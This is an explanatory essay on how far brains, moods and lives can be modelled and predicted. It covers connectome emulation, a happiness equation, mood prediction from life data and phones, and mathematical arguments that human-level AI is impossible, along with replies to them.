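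In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes how Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, used a replica of such a brain to control a simulated body in March 2026. The simulated fly walked, turned and groomed its antennae without recorded movements to copy. Each simulated neuron followed the same simple rule: it added up its inputs, gradually lost charge and fired when the charge passed a threshold.

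This is also a small test of Kassan's argument. At one line of code per synapse, a model of the fly's brain would need 50 million lines, a quarter more than his figure for Windows. Eon Systems could instead use one rule for all the neurons and store the wiring as data.

The simulated fly cannot form memories, because nothing it experiences changes its connections. An emulation of Anna with the same limitation might react to her friends' remark but would not hold it against them the next day. This is a serious gap, because so much of emotion depends on what happened earlier.

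A larger map followed in September 2026. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that the map contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of one person's work, even with AI to help trace the cells. The researchers found that male and female flies share most of their wiring. Just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ between the sexes, but these neurons can direct the same sensory information towards different behaviour. If people are at all similar, a small error in a brain map could change how a copy built from it reacts.

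The mapping of mammal brains is much further behind. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest detailed map of a mouse brain covered one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample was about the same size, less than a millionth of a brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Researchers have run computer simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these used simplified neurons and were not based on a map of a real human brain.

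At the male fly's rate of about 3,800 neurons per person-year, mapping the roadmap's 100 billion human neurons would take roughly 26 million person-years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping a human brain would cost $10 trillion, and probably more, because human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The price per neuron would have to fall another ten-thousandfold to bring the total to $1 billion. It has fallen 165-fold so far, so this is a large practical barrier but not an absurd one. The raw images would also take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes before compression.

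Some projects are trying to model living people's brains in much less detail. 张 (2026), in *覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建*, describes individual brain models of 6,986 people from 16 countries, which researchers fitted to scans taken at rest. Each model has 90 regions in place of billions of neurons. Using the models, the researchers found differences between healthy people and people with dementia, but they have yet to test whether the models can predict how one person's brain will change. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years collecting, and notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

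Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond. For emotion, this may be the most important omission. Sensors can track only a small fraction of the hundreds of such signals, and electron microscopes reveal little about them. Recording more neurons does not solve this, because several different sets of hidden properties can produce the same activity. Researchers would have to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see what changes, which they can do in worms and flies but only to a very limited extent in people.

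A human emulation would also be difficult to test, because researchers need recordings from a living brain to check how the copy behaves, and the present method of mapping every synapse destroys the brain. They could compare an emulation of Anna with what she had done before she died, but they could not test whether it predicted how she would react at the next party.

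## Predicting moods and lives from many variables, 2014 to 2026

A statistical model is much easier to test than a copied brain, because researchers can compare each prediction with what a living person says or does next. Researchers can also use such models to test the argument from complexity directly. If people's reactions depend on a great many variables, adding variables should improve the predictions, and researchers can measure how close to complete those predictions become.

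### An equation for happiness

One of the more successful models of emotion is also one of the smallest. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 volunteers make 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the volunteers moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The researchers fitted this equation to the ratings:

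happiness(t) = w0 + w1 × Σ γ^(t−j) × CR(j) + w2 × Σ γ^(t−j) × EV(j) + w3 × Σ γ^(t−j) × RPE(j)

Each Σ adds up the trials, numbered j, from the first to the current one, t. The terms are:

- CR, the certain reward, is the sure amount if the player took it, and zero if the player gambled.
- EV, the expected value, is the average of the gamble's two outcomes.
- RPE, the reward prediction error, is what the gamble paid minus its expected value. Both RPE and EV are zero if the player took the sure amount.
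- γ, the forgetting factor, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the effect of a trial each time another one follows.
- w0 is the player's baseline happiness, and w1, w2 and w3 are the weights of the three influences.

In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 people, using euros and a happiness scale from 0 to 1. On average, the baseline was 0.60, the three weights were 0.14, 0.06 and 0.15, and the forgetting factor was 0.81.

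Suppose Anna has these average values and gambles on winning either €0.40 or nothing. The expected value is €0.20. If she wins, the prediction error is also €0.20, and her happiness is:

0.60 + 0.06 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.642

If she then takes a sure €0.15, the 0.042 she gained from the first trial shrinks to 81% of its size, and the new reward adds to it:

0.60 + 0.81 × 0.042 + 0.14 × 0.15 = 0.655

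If she had lost the first gamble, the prediction error would have been -€0.20 and her happiness would have been 0.582, although she would have been no poorer. If the gamble had been between losing €0.40 and losing nothing, the same result of €0 would have raised her happiness to 0.618. Expectations matter so much that the original volunteers, whose money grew from £20 to about £28.50 on average, ended the experiment no happier than they began it.

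On average, the equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a volunteer's ratings, though the figure varied widely from person to person. It follows one person's ups and downs, unlike the Battleship formula, which described the average feelings of groups of players. However, the researchers chose the equation's five numbers separately for each volunteer to match the same ratings it was meant to explain.

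Rutledge and colleagues also put a shorter version of the game in a phone app, where 18,420 people played it and gave over 200,000 ratings. They divided the players into 92 groups, and all three influences had positive weights in every group. They then tested the equation on new data by using the weights from the first experiment to predict the ratings in three others, including the phone game. In each, the median share of variation explained was above 23%. The same few influences seem to matter to most people, but a good part of the original fit came from adjusting the equation to each person.

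The replication supports the same conclusion. The equation accounted for 54% of the variation when Vanhasbroeck and colleagues fitted each person separately, but only 32% when they used a method that pulled each person's estimates towards the group average. They also tested eight alternative equations, and the original fitted best for only about a quarter of the participants. A simpler equation without expectations fitted best for another fifth. Personality questionnaires did not explain these differences.

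The equation also depends on the game. In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016) gave players a partner. The partner's rewards also affected the players' happiness, and unequal outcomes lowered it whichever player came out ahead. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* used a game in which players had to learn which option was more likely to win, and found that their happiness depended more on how surprising it was to win or lose than on how surprising the amount was. Replacing the terms for money with terms for the chance of winning raised the share of variation in happiness explained from 43% to 58% when the odds were stable, and from 48% to 62% when they kept changing.

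*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) added one term to the original equation, a gradual drift in happiness over the session. This version accounted for 64% to 69% of the variation in three groups of players and 47% in a clinical group. These figures are high for so few variables, and adding the right one clearly helps.

But the experimenters had also arranged for little to happen except wins and losses. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues warn that the equation works only in this kind of game, because outside it people may never have a truly certain option. To apply it to the party, someone would have to assign an expected value in euros to walking into the kitchen.

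### Thousands of variables, six outcomes

Outside the laboratory, a modeller cannot keep other influences out and has to measure them instead. The most thorough test of this approach was the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how the lives of children and their families would turn out, including the children's school grades. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the contest. It did not concern emotion, but it is relevant by analogy because school grades, like reactions to gossip, depend on personal history, relationships and circumstances.

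The contest used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the parents and, later, the children and their teachers. They had also visited the homes to test the children and observe the neighbourhood. By the time the children were nine, the data contained 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. Contestants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", whether the family had suffered material hardship, whether it had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had taken part in job training.

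The organisers gave the contestants the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest for testing. They scored predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every family. Of the 160 teams that submitted valid entries, the best scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the squared errors were 20% smaller than those from predicting the average, so the typical error was about 11% smaller.

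The organisers also built a simple model with four variables. Three were the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The best entries were only slightly better than this model, and many entries were worse. (Scores for the yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare with one another. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that layoffs affected 21% of families in the training data and evictions only 6%.)

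The choice of method made little difference. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them hardly helped. Most teams were wrong about the same families, usually those with unusual outcomes, such as very high or very low grades. This suggests a common limit, but all the teams had learned from the same data, so the limit could have arisen either because the data lacked important information or because they covered too few families.

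Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables. She thought it was too early to know which.

### Why the predictions missed

To find out, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, who included some of the organisers, interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They deliberately included many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted.

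Lundberg and colleagues divided the error of any prediction into irreducible error and learning error. If three children gave identical answers to all 12,942 questions but had grades of 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0, a program would have to predict the same grade for all three. The best prediction would be their average, 3.0, which gives a mean squared error of 0.67. This is the irreducible error. If the program had been trained on too few such children and predicted 2.5 instead, the mean squared error would rise to 0.92, and the extra 0.25 would be learning error.

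The error is irreducible only for a given set of questions. A new question that distinguished the three children would reduce it. *As good as it gets* describes a way to estimate the smallest error a dataset allows, by checking how much outcomes differ between cases that are nearly identical in the data.

The interviews revealed three sources of irreducible error. One was events that happened after the last measurement. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed and Bella began to struggle at school. Such events could also be trivial. Charles, who attended school online, spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. The study measured his grades that term, and his average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

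Another source of error was influences that nobody had asked about. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when her mother could not be relied on. The last source was crude measurement. When a survey asked Hennessey at age nine how close she felt to her mother, the lowest available answer was "not very close". The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model had predicted a grade average of 2.71 for Hennessey, but her actual average was 1.25.

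These stories are plausible, but they explain the outcomes in hindsight. Many children play video games in a basement, and some of them get good grades. Forty interviews can show that each source of error probably exists, but not how much each contributes.

Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing survey questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Each family seemed to need different questions. One boy's landlord had built a gym in the basement so that the boy could pursue his interest in fitness, and no survey designer would think to ask about that. These findings are some of the best evidence for Denning's claim that the relevant context has no end, at least when predicting lives over six years.

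Asking more questions also makes a model harder to estimate. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the list to 1,000 variables and allows only pairs of them to interact. The model would still have 500,500 parameters to estimate from the grades of the 2,121 children available to the contestants. Modern methods can set most of the parameters to zero, but with so few cases they will often set the wrong ones to zero.

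### Mood from a phone

Lundberg and colleagues expected predictions to be better over very short periods, such as a day. Mood studies can test this, because participants report how they feel now or have felt in the past hour. These studies are also about emotion itself. Most recent ones use smartphones, which can automatically record where participants go, how much they move and how often they look at the screen.

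*Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* (Zhu, Yang and Thompson, 2026) studied 133 adults in and around St. Louis for two weeks. Five times a day, participants rated their past hour on four pleasant feelings, such as calm, and four unpleasant ones, such as worry. Their phones recorded locations, calls and screen use. The researchers trained several models on the earlier answers and tested them on each person's last four.

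The benchmark predicted that each person's mood would match their average so far. It used no phone data and could never predict a change of mood, but it did surprisingly well.

| What the prediction used | Variation explained, unpleasant feelings | Variation explained, pleasant feelings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone data, without knowing whose phone it was | 5% | 11% |
| The person's own average | 40% | 36% |
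| Phone data and the person's past moods | 45% | 33% |

The benchmark does well because people differ in their usual mood. If Anna is usually cheerful and her sister is usually gloomy, predicting "cheerful" for Anna and "gloomy" for her sister will usually be right. Predicting when Anna will be less cheerful than usual is harder. For unpleasant feelings, the full model explained about 8% of the variation that the averages left unexplained. For pleasant feelings, it was not reliably better than the averages.

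Earlier studies often left out this benchmark. *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (2026) discusses one study that reported an average correlation of about 0.59 between predicted and actual hourly moods in students with depression. According to the paper, without the benchmark nobody can tell how much the phone data improved on predictions from each person's average alone.

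Two weeks may be too short to learn someone's habits, but a longer study had much the same problem. In *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026) followed 24 students for up to a year and used sleep, movement and phone use to try to predict the students' daily ratings of their own sadness, happiness, interest, irritability and stress.

A model trained on many students' combined data explained 14% to 38% of the variation in each feeling when the same students appeared in both the training and test data. On students it had not been trained on, it scored between -0.11 and 0.01, where a negative score is worse than guessing the average. The first result may be partly due to phone habits helping to identify a person. A student who rarely leaves home will produce similar phone data on Monday and Tuesday, and will probably have a similar mood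 on both days.

Adding each student's identity raised the scores to between 18% and 49%, but a model with identity alone did about as well. The researchers also trained a separate model for each student. These models had the lowest errors overall, but they did worse than guessing the average when the researchers scored each round of testing separately. After removing days with poor data, the researchers had only about 116 days per student for models that used 21 behavioural measures.

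Even the useful signals differed from student to student. How often a student unlocked their phone was the most common predictor of happiness, but it was among the four best predictors for only half of the students. A sample of 24 is too small to rule out patterns that hold for most people. Still, *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* (2026), another year-long study, also found that how well its models worked depended heavily on the person. They improved on a simple personal baseline for some participants but not others.

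The gambling equation explained about half of the variation in each person's happiness with three kinds of input, while phones supplied far more data that explained very little. The comparison somewhat favours the equation, because its numbers came from the same ratings it explained. But the main reason for the gap is probably that the equation includes the events people were reacting to. A phone can record that Anna was at a certain address on Saturday night and kept checking her screen, but not what her friends said.

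### Which limits more data would remove

"More data" can mean more people, more variables or better measurements, and these help with different problems.

| Cause of error | Would more people help? | Would more variables help? | What else would help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing variables | No | Yes, if they are the right ones | Finding out what people were reacting to |
| Too few cases | Yes | No, they make it worse | Knowing in advance which variables matter |
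| Measurement error | Not for predicting one person | Only if they measure the same thing again | Finer scales and repeated questions |
| Later events | No | Only if they give warning of the event | Predicting over a shorter time |

Missing variables and too few cases both limit prediction in practice, and fixing one problem can worsen the other. Governments and companies hold records on millions of people, which would solve the shortage of cases. Lundberg and colleagues caution that these records may be less useful for prediction than survey answers, because nobody collected them for that purpose. Tax records show what Bella's father earned but not how she got on with him. Messages and diaries contain more of what people react to, and language models can now process them in bulk.

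Data from more people would also reveal little about what is unique to Anna. Researchers need more data from Anna herself, and she can answer only so many questions a day. After five years, she may have changed jobs, friends and habits, and her early answers may no longer describe her.

Measurement error also limits how much a model can explain, as Spearman's formula implies, and Zhu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of that limit. Differences between people's averages accounted for 40% of the variation in unpleasant feelings, which leaves 60% for changes within people and for error. The reliability of those changes was 0.64, so about 36% of that 60%, or 22% of the total, was error. A perfect model could therefore have explained about 78% of the variation, and the best actual model explained 45%. On this estimate, measurement error accounts for about two-fifths of the 55% that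 model left unexplained.

Later events are the only one of the four causes that earlier data often cannot address at all. Some can be anticipated, as when a parent has been ill for years, but no survey of nine-year-olds could have revealed which room Charles would work in six years later. Unforeseeable events limit forecasts of how someone will feel next month more than they limit a behavioural model, which takes the situation as an input. To predict how Anna will feel next Saturday, a forecaster would have to foresee the party, the friends and the remark, whereas a behavioural model is given the remark and only has to predict how she reacts to it.

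## Claims of mathematical impossibility, 2022 to 2026

Finer scales, repeated questions and shorter forecasts would probably have improved the predictions of grades and moods, but two groups of critics think no such improvements could ever lead to human-level AI. One group argues from the physics of complex systems that nobody can write down a good enough model of a person. The other argues from the theory of computation that no machine could learn such a model from examples in a realistic time.

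### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith of the University at Buffalo set out the first argument in a book. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim that nobody will ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. In simplified form, they argue as follows:

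1. The only way to build human-level AI is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, which is roughly the brain and nervous system at work.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

Therefore human-level AI is impossible.

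This claim resembles the argument from complexity, but it does not depend on the number of variables. On this view, a bigger computer would not help because it would have no adequate model to run.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three senses of "impossible". Something is technically impossible if present technology cannot do it, physically impossible if it would break a law of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics alone rules out a solution. They mainly mean the third. One of their examples is the halting problem. No program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

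Their other example, a general formula for the paths of several bodies that attract one another by gravity, rather weakens their case. Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, points out that NASA returned samples from an asteroid 200 million miles away and crashed a spacecraft into another asteroid to change its course. The engineers had no such formula, but they could approximate the paths closely enough.

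A spacecraft's journey is fairly easy to model because the bodies involved stay the same throughout. Landgrebe and Smith think living things are much harder to model because they have all seven properties below. The examples in the last column are not theirs.

| Property | What it means | Example in a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evolutionary character | Parts come and go, and new kinds of part or interaction appear | Brain cells form new connections and lose old ones |
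| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part affect one another differently | The same chemical excites one brain cell and quietens another |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act at once | Gravity pulls on the blood while electrical forces carry nerve signals |
| Non-ergodicity | The average of one case over time may differ from the average of many cases | Anna's average mood this year differs from the average mood at the party |
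| Drivenness | Energy from outside keeps the system from settling down | People eat |
| Context-dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing | Food becomes part of the body |
| Chaos | Small differences at the start can become large ones | One bad night's sleep leads to a quarrel that changes a friendship |

### Chaos in one line

A very simple rule can be chaotic. Take a number x between 0 and 1, multiply it by 1 − x and then by 4, and do the same to the result:

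x → 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943. Suppose a forecaster knows the rule perfectly but measures the starting value as 0.300001, an error of one millionth.

| Step | Actual value | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

The forecast is excellent for ten steps and useless after twenty. To see why, write x as sin²θ, where θ is an angle. Then:

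4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

Each step doubles the angle and any error in it. After twenty steps the error has grown about a million times and is as large as the range of possible values. Measuring the starting angle twice as precisely extends the forecast by only one step. A forecast for step 100 would need a starting value correct to about 30 decimal places.

The forecaster still knows a great deal about how the numbers behave. For almost every starting value, the share of steps that fall below a given x approaches (2/π) × arcsin(√x), with the angle in radians. About 20% of the values are below 0.1, another 20% are above 0.9, and only 6% are between 0.45 and 0.55. (One exception is a starting value of 0.75, which never changes.) The forecast also has the right pattern from one step to the next. For example, a value near 0.5 is always followed by a value near 1. Without the starting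 values, nobody could tell from two long printouts which was the forecast.

So a program can reproduce typical behaviour even when exact prediction is impossible. Jonathan Simon makes the same point about hurricanes. Nobody can say well in advance which houses a hurricane will hit, but a computer can generate a model hurricane that does the kinds of things hurricanes do. Some evidence suggests that activity in the cortex is sometimes chaotic or weakly chaotic. If it is, tiny unmeasured differences could decide whether Anna laughs or walks out when she overhears her friends. This would limit how well anyone could predict her reaction, but a program could still react as people like Anna do.

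The rule is a much easier case than a brain because it never changes and the forecaster knows it from the start. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly reply that nobody has the equations for a brain and that six other properties remain. The example shows only that chaos by itself does not prevent imitation.

In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say that computers can at best emulate the mind partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. Farmers and pilots find forecasts extremely useful, so a partial model of people might be useful too. The question is how partial it can be and still be good enough.

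### History and averages

The behaviour of a complex system may also depend on much more than its last step or two. Anna's reaction to a joke tonight may depend on a quarrel in March, which a model using only present data would leave out.

But a model can include the past, as Rutledge and colleagues' happiness equation does with its forgetting factor. The equation works because the experimenters knew which events mattered. In Anna's life, the quarrel in March may matter while thousands of other events do not, and nobody has a record of most of them. Dependence on history therefore creates a serious problem of missing data, but it does not by itself make people impossible to model mathematically.

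Non-ergodicity is less familiar. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, explain what happens otherwise with a gamble described by Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money grows to 1.5 times its size or shrinks to 0.6 times its size, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round:

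(1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05

But a player who wins one round and loses one ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds, the typical player ends up with about 50p. The expected average is about £13,000 because a few very lucky players hold nearly all the money.

An average can be just as misleading about emotions. Even if a study finds that talking about anger calms people down on average, doing so may make Anna angrier every time. This is a good reason to distinguish aggregate from individual prediction, but a weaker reason to think that nobody can model a non-ergodic process. A short program can simulate the gamble and calculate that about 14% of players finish with more than they started with. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the gamble is too simple to generalise from, since real complex systems lack its regularity.

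Landgrebe and Smith also use non-ergodicity to argue against machine learning. A learning program adjusts itself to make as few errors as possible on its training examples. If it does well on those, it can be relied on to do well on later cases only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep producing new kinds of cases, so success in training does not guarantee success later.

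They are right that patterns learned from old data are not guaranteed to hold in new cases. A program that learned slang in 1990 would misunderstand many teenagers today. But it would still understand some of what they said, and its owners could retrain it. Old patterns can carry over to a greater or lesser degree, and the lack of a guarantee does not determine how well they do.

Landgrebe and Smith go further and predict that language models will not cope with sequences of words, or pieces of words, that were absent from their training text. This prediction is already false as stated. Almost any long paragraph is a sequence that nobody has written before, and language models routinely respond sensibly to such paragraphs.

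Landgrebe and Smith think people avoid this trouble because the human brain can respond adequately to a new situation without preparation. Jonathan Simon thinks people are less capable than that and get by on rough rules that usually work, which computers can follow too. Most investors, for example, fail to beat the market. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a particular street at three o'clock a month from now, so people pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion.

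### Does a machine have to emulate a brain?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher also at Buffalo, wrote one of the most detailed replies to the book. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) first objects to the word "impossible". The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable assumes that a solution exists and derives a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They explain why each available method fails, and repeatedly refer to "existing" mathematics and "known" types of model. At most, this shows that nobody currently knows how to model a brain.

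Landgrebe and Smith had already considered whether new mathematics might help. They argued that it would take discoveries even more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had concluded that no such advance would ever be possible. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

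Rapaport also questions whether AI needs to emulate the brain, since a simulation that produced the same results might be enough. Two people can sort a hand of cards by different methods and end up with the cards in the same order. Similarly, a program that comforts Anna does not need to follow the same steps as a friend's brain.

Landgrebe and Smith sometimes use "emulation" more loosely, to mean imitating behaviour. This makes their first premise more plausible, since human-level AI may not need to reproduce internal steps, but it makes their second less plausible, since imitation may not need exact prediction. Turing's digital computer, for example, could imitate the differential analyser without predicting any particular answer.

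Rapaport also argues that AI only has to fall within the human range, since people vary in ability and make plenty of mistakes. He credits this point to his colleague Stuart Shapiro. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that the cars only need to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He also argues that leaving things out is often an advantage, and gives the example of a balloonist, who would fly no better by keeping track of every atom of gas.

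Rapaport is a little unfair when he takes Landgrebe and Smith's word "adequate" to mean "perfect". Jonathan Simon quotes their definition, which allows an adequate model to be approximate if its errors do not matter for the task. But this milder standard makes their third premise much harder to defend. They would have to show that any model of people will have errors that matter for something human-level AI must do. Chaos, history and non-ergodicity explain why there will be errors, but not why they would be too large.

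Even if nobody could make a faithful copy of a human mind, a machine might have a different mind of comparable ability. Jonathan Simon compares this with the SP-1200, an electronic instrument that hip-hop producers used to make drumbeats. It still made music, although it could not reproduce all the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing.

Walid Saba, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, was more sympathetic to the book. In his 2022 review, also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, he calls the book's case perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI, but he has two reservations. The first is that "never" is a very long time, and someone may yet discover the mathematics that mental processes require.

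Saba's second reservation is more damaging because it does not depend on a future discovery. People can already build systems whose behaviour they cannot model. For example, a program in Lisp, an old programming language popular in AI, can change its own behaviour while it runs. No general method can predict what all such programs will do, yet they run on ordinary computers. Similarly, engineers design the training procedure for a language model but have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

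Landgrebe and Smith could answer that any program is a mathematical model, and that running it is a way of predicting what it does. But if running a program counts as having a model, their third premise means that no program will ever behave enough like a person, which is more or less the conclusion they set out to prove.

### The second edition and after

In their second edition (2025), Landgrebe and Smith keep the core argument and add a chapter on the status of physics, where they answer an objection that they explain in a 2026 essay. According to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. The brain is a physical system, so it seems a computer could simulate it.

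Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is physical, but they reply that the principle is a conjecture and that physics has good models mainly of artificial or highly idealised settings. Applying the principle to a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, as well as information about everything around them. Even a perfect simulation would follow only one course of events and could not forecast an open world.

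These are good replies to anyone who thinks that physics alone shows that human-level AI is achievable. But Landgrebe and Smith concede a lot when they write that they do not consider a complex system uncomputable once someone knows how it works. They claim that nobody can get the equations and measurements, which they call "in-practice unobtainability". This would still be a barrier in principle if no amount of ingenuity could ever overcome it. They support that stronger claim with their belief that the human mind cannot create the necessary mathematics, so Rapaport's objection still stands.

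The second edition also adds material on practical intelligence, the skill that guides most of what people do without conscious thought. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody could ever give a machine training data for it. This is close to Denning's claim about tacit knowledge, and it seems too strong. A nurse may be unable to explain how to calm a frightened patient, but a camera can record the nurse doing it. Such recordings are data, even though they leave out a good deal, such as what the nurse feels through a hand on the patient's shoulder.

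Supporters of neural networks also often cite the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, provided the inputs stay within fixed limits. Landgrebe and Smith correctly point out that the theorem guarantees only that such a network exists. Finding it from a limited number of examples is a separate problem, which the second group of critics claims to have proved intractable.

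### The Ingenia theorem

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues published *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* in the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*. They imagined an engineer called Dr Ingenia who tries to build human-like AI by machine learning under highly idealised conditions. They reasoned that if the task is intractable for Dr Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

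Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gives the formal statement in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The problem is called AI-by-Learning. The engineer can draw examples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. The engineer must then find a program A, no longer than a fixed length K, that satisfies:

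Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn at random, and n measures its size. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) is the subset that would count as human-like in that situation. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat it.

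The required margin is tiny and may shrink as n grows, as long as it stays above 1/n^d for some fixed number d. Suppose Anna leaves the party in tears and a guest could do 100 things, five of which are human-like. A random choice succeeds 5% of the time. If n is 1,000 and the margin is 1/n², the program only has to succeed 5.0001% of the time. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, if its chance of success does not shrink too fast.

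If the theorem applied to human behaviour, even a very poor approximation would be infeasible, so the approximate methods that are often good enough for intractable problems would not help.

Van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove the theorem by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would also provide a fast solution to another that is already known to be intractable. They used a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides examples that each consist of a string of n zeros and ones, called x, and a single digit y, which is also zero or one. They also promise that one of two things is true:

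- Some efficient program, no longer than a given length, always gets y right from x.
- No program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

The problem is to find out which. In outline, a fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve it as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour in it. There are two possible behaviours and only one is right, so a random choice succeeds half the time.
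2. Run the learning method on the examples to get a program.
3. Test the program on new examples. Repeat the process several times, since the method may fail on some attempts.
4. If one of the programs does noticeably better than 50%, the first case is true. If none does, the second is almost certainly true.

Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable under the usual assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore concluded that creating human-like AI by learning is intractable too.

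### Which distribution?

In a 2026 reply in the same journal, Guerzhoy identifies a gap in the first step of the reduction. Perfect-vs-Chance uses strings and digits, not situations that people face and things they do, so a method that learns human behaviour may be unable to solve it.

Guerzhoy traces the gap to the letter D, which stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument but can be any distribution from which a computer can draw samples quickly in the proof. The proof applies to a method that has to succeed on every such distribution, but building human-like AI doesn't require such a method. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no method can efficiently learn everything that a computer can efficiently do.

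A learning method required to succeed on every distribution would have to handle puzzles like Turing's Manchester program as well as people, and failing at such puzzles would not show that it must fail with people.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each labelled with what it contains. If the photographs replace the situations and the labels replace the behaviours, the same reasoning implies that learning to label ImageNet is intractable. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that did it well. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivial, so it is not a reliable guide to whether harder tasks are possible.

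These tasks are learnable because their data have structure. Neighbouring parts of a photograph are related, and the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to such patterns. Human behaviour has structure too. For example, a chess player's moves nearly always follow the rules. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one logic puzzle hard because no fast method solves every puzzle of its kind. Some of those puzzles have a simple form that makes them easy.

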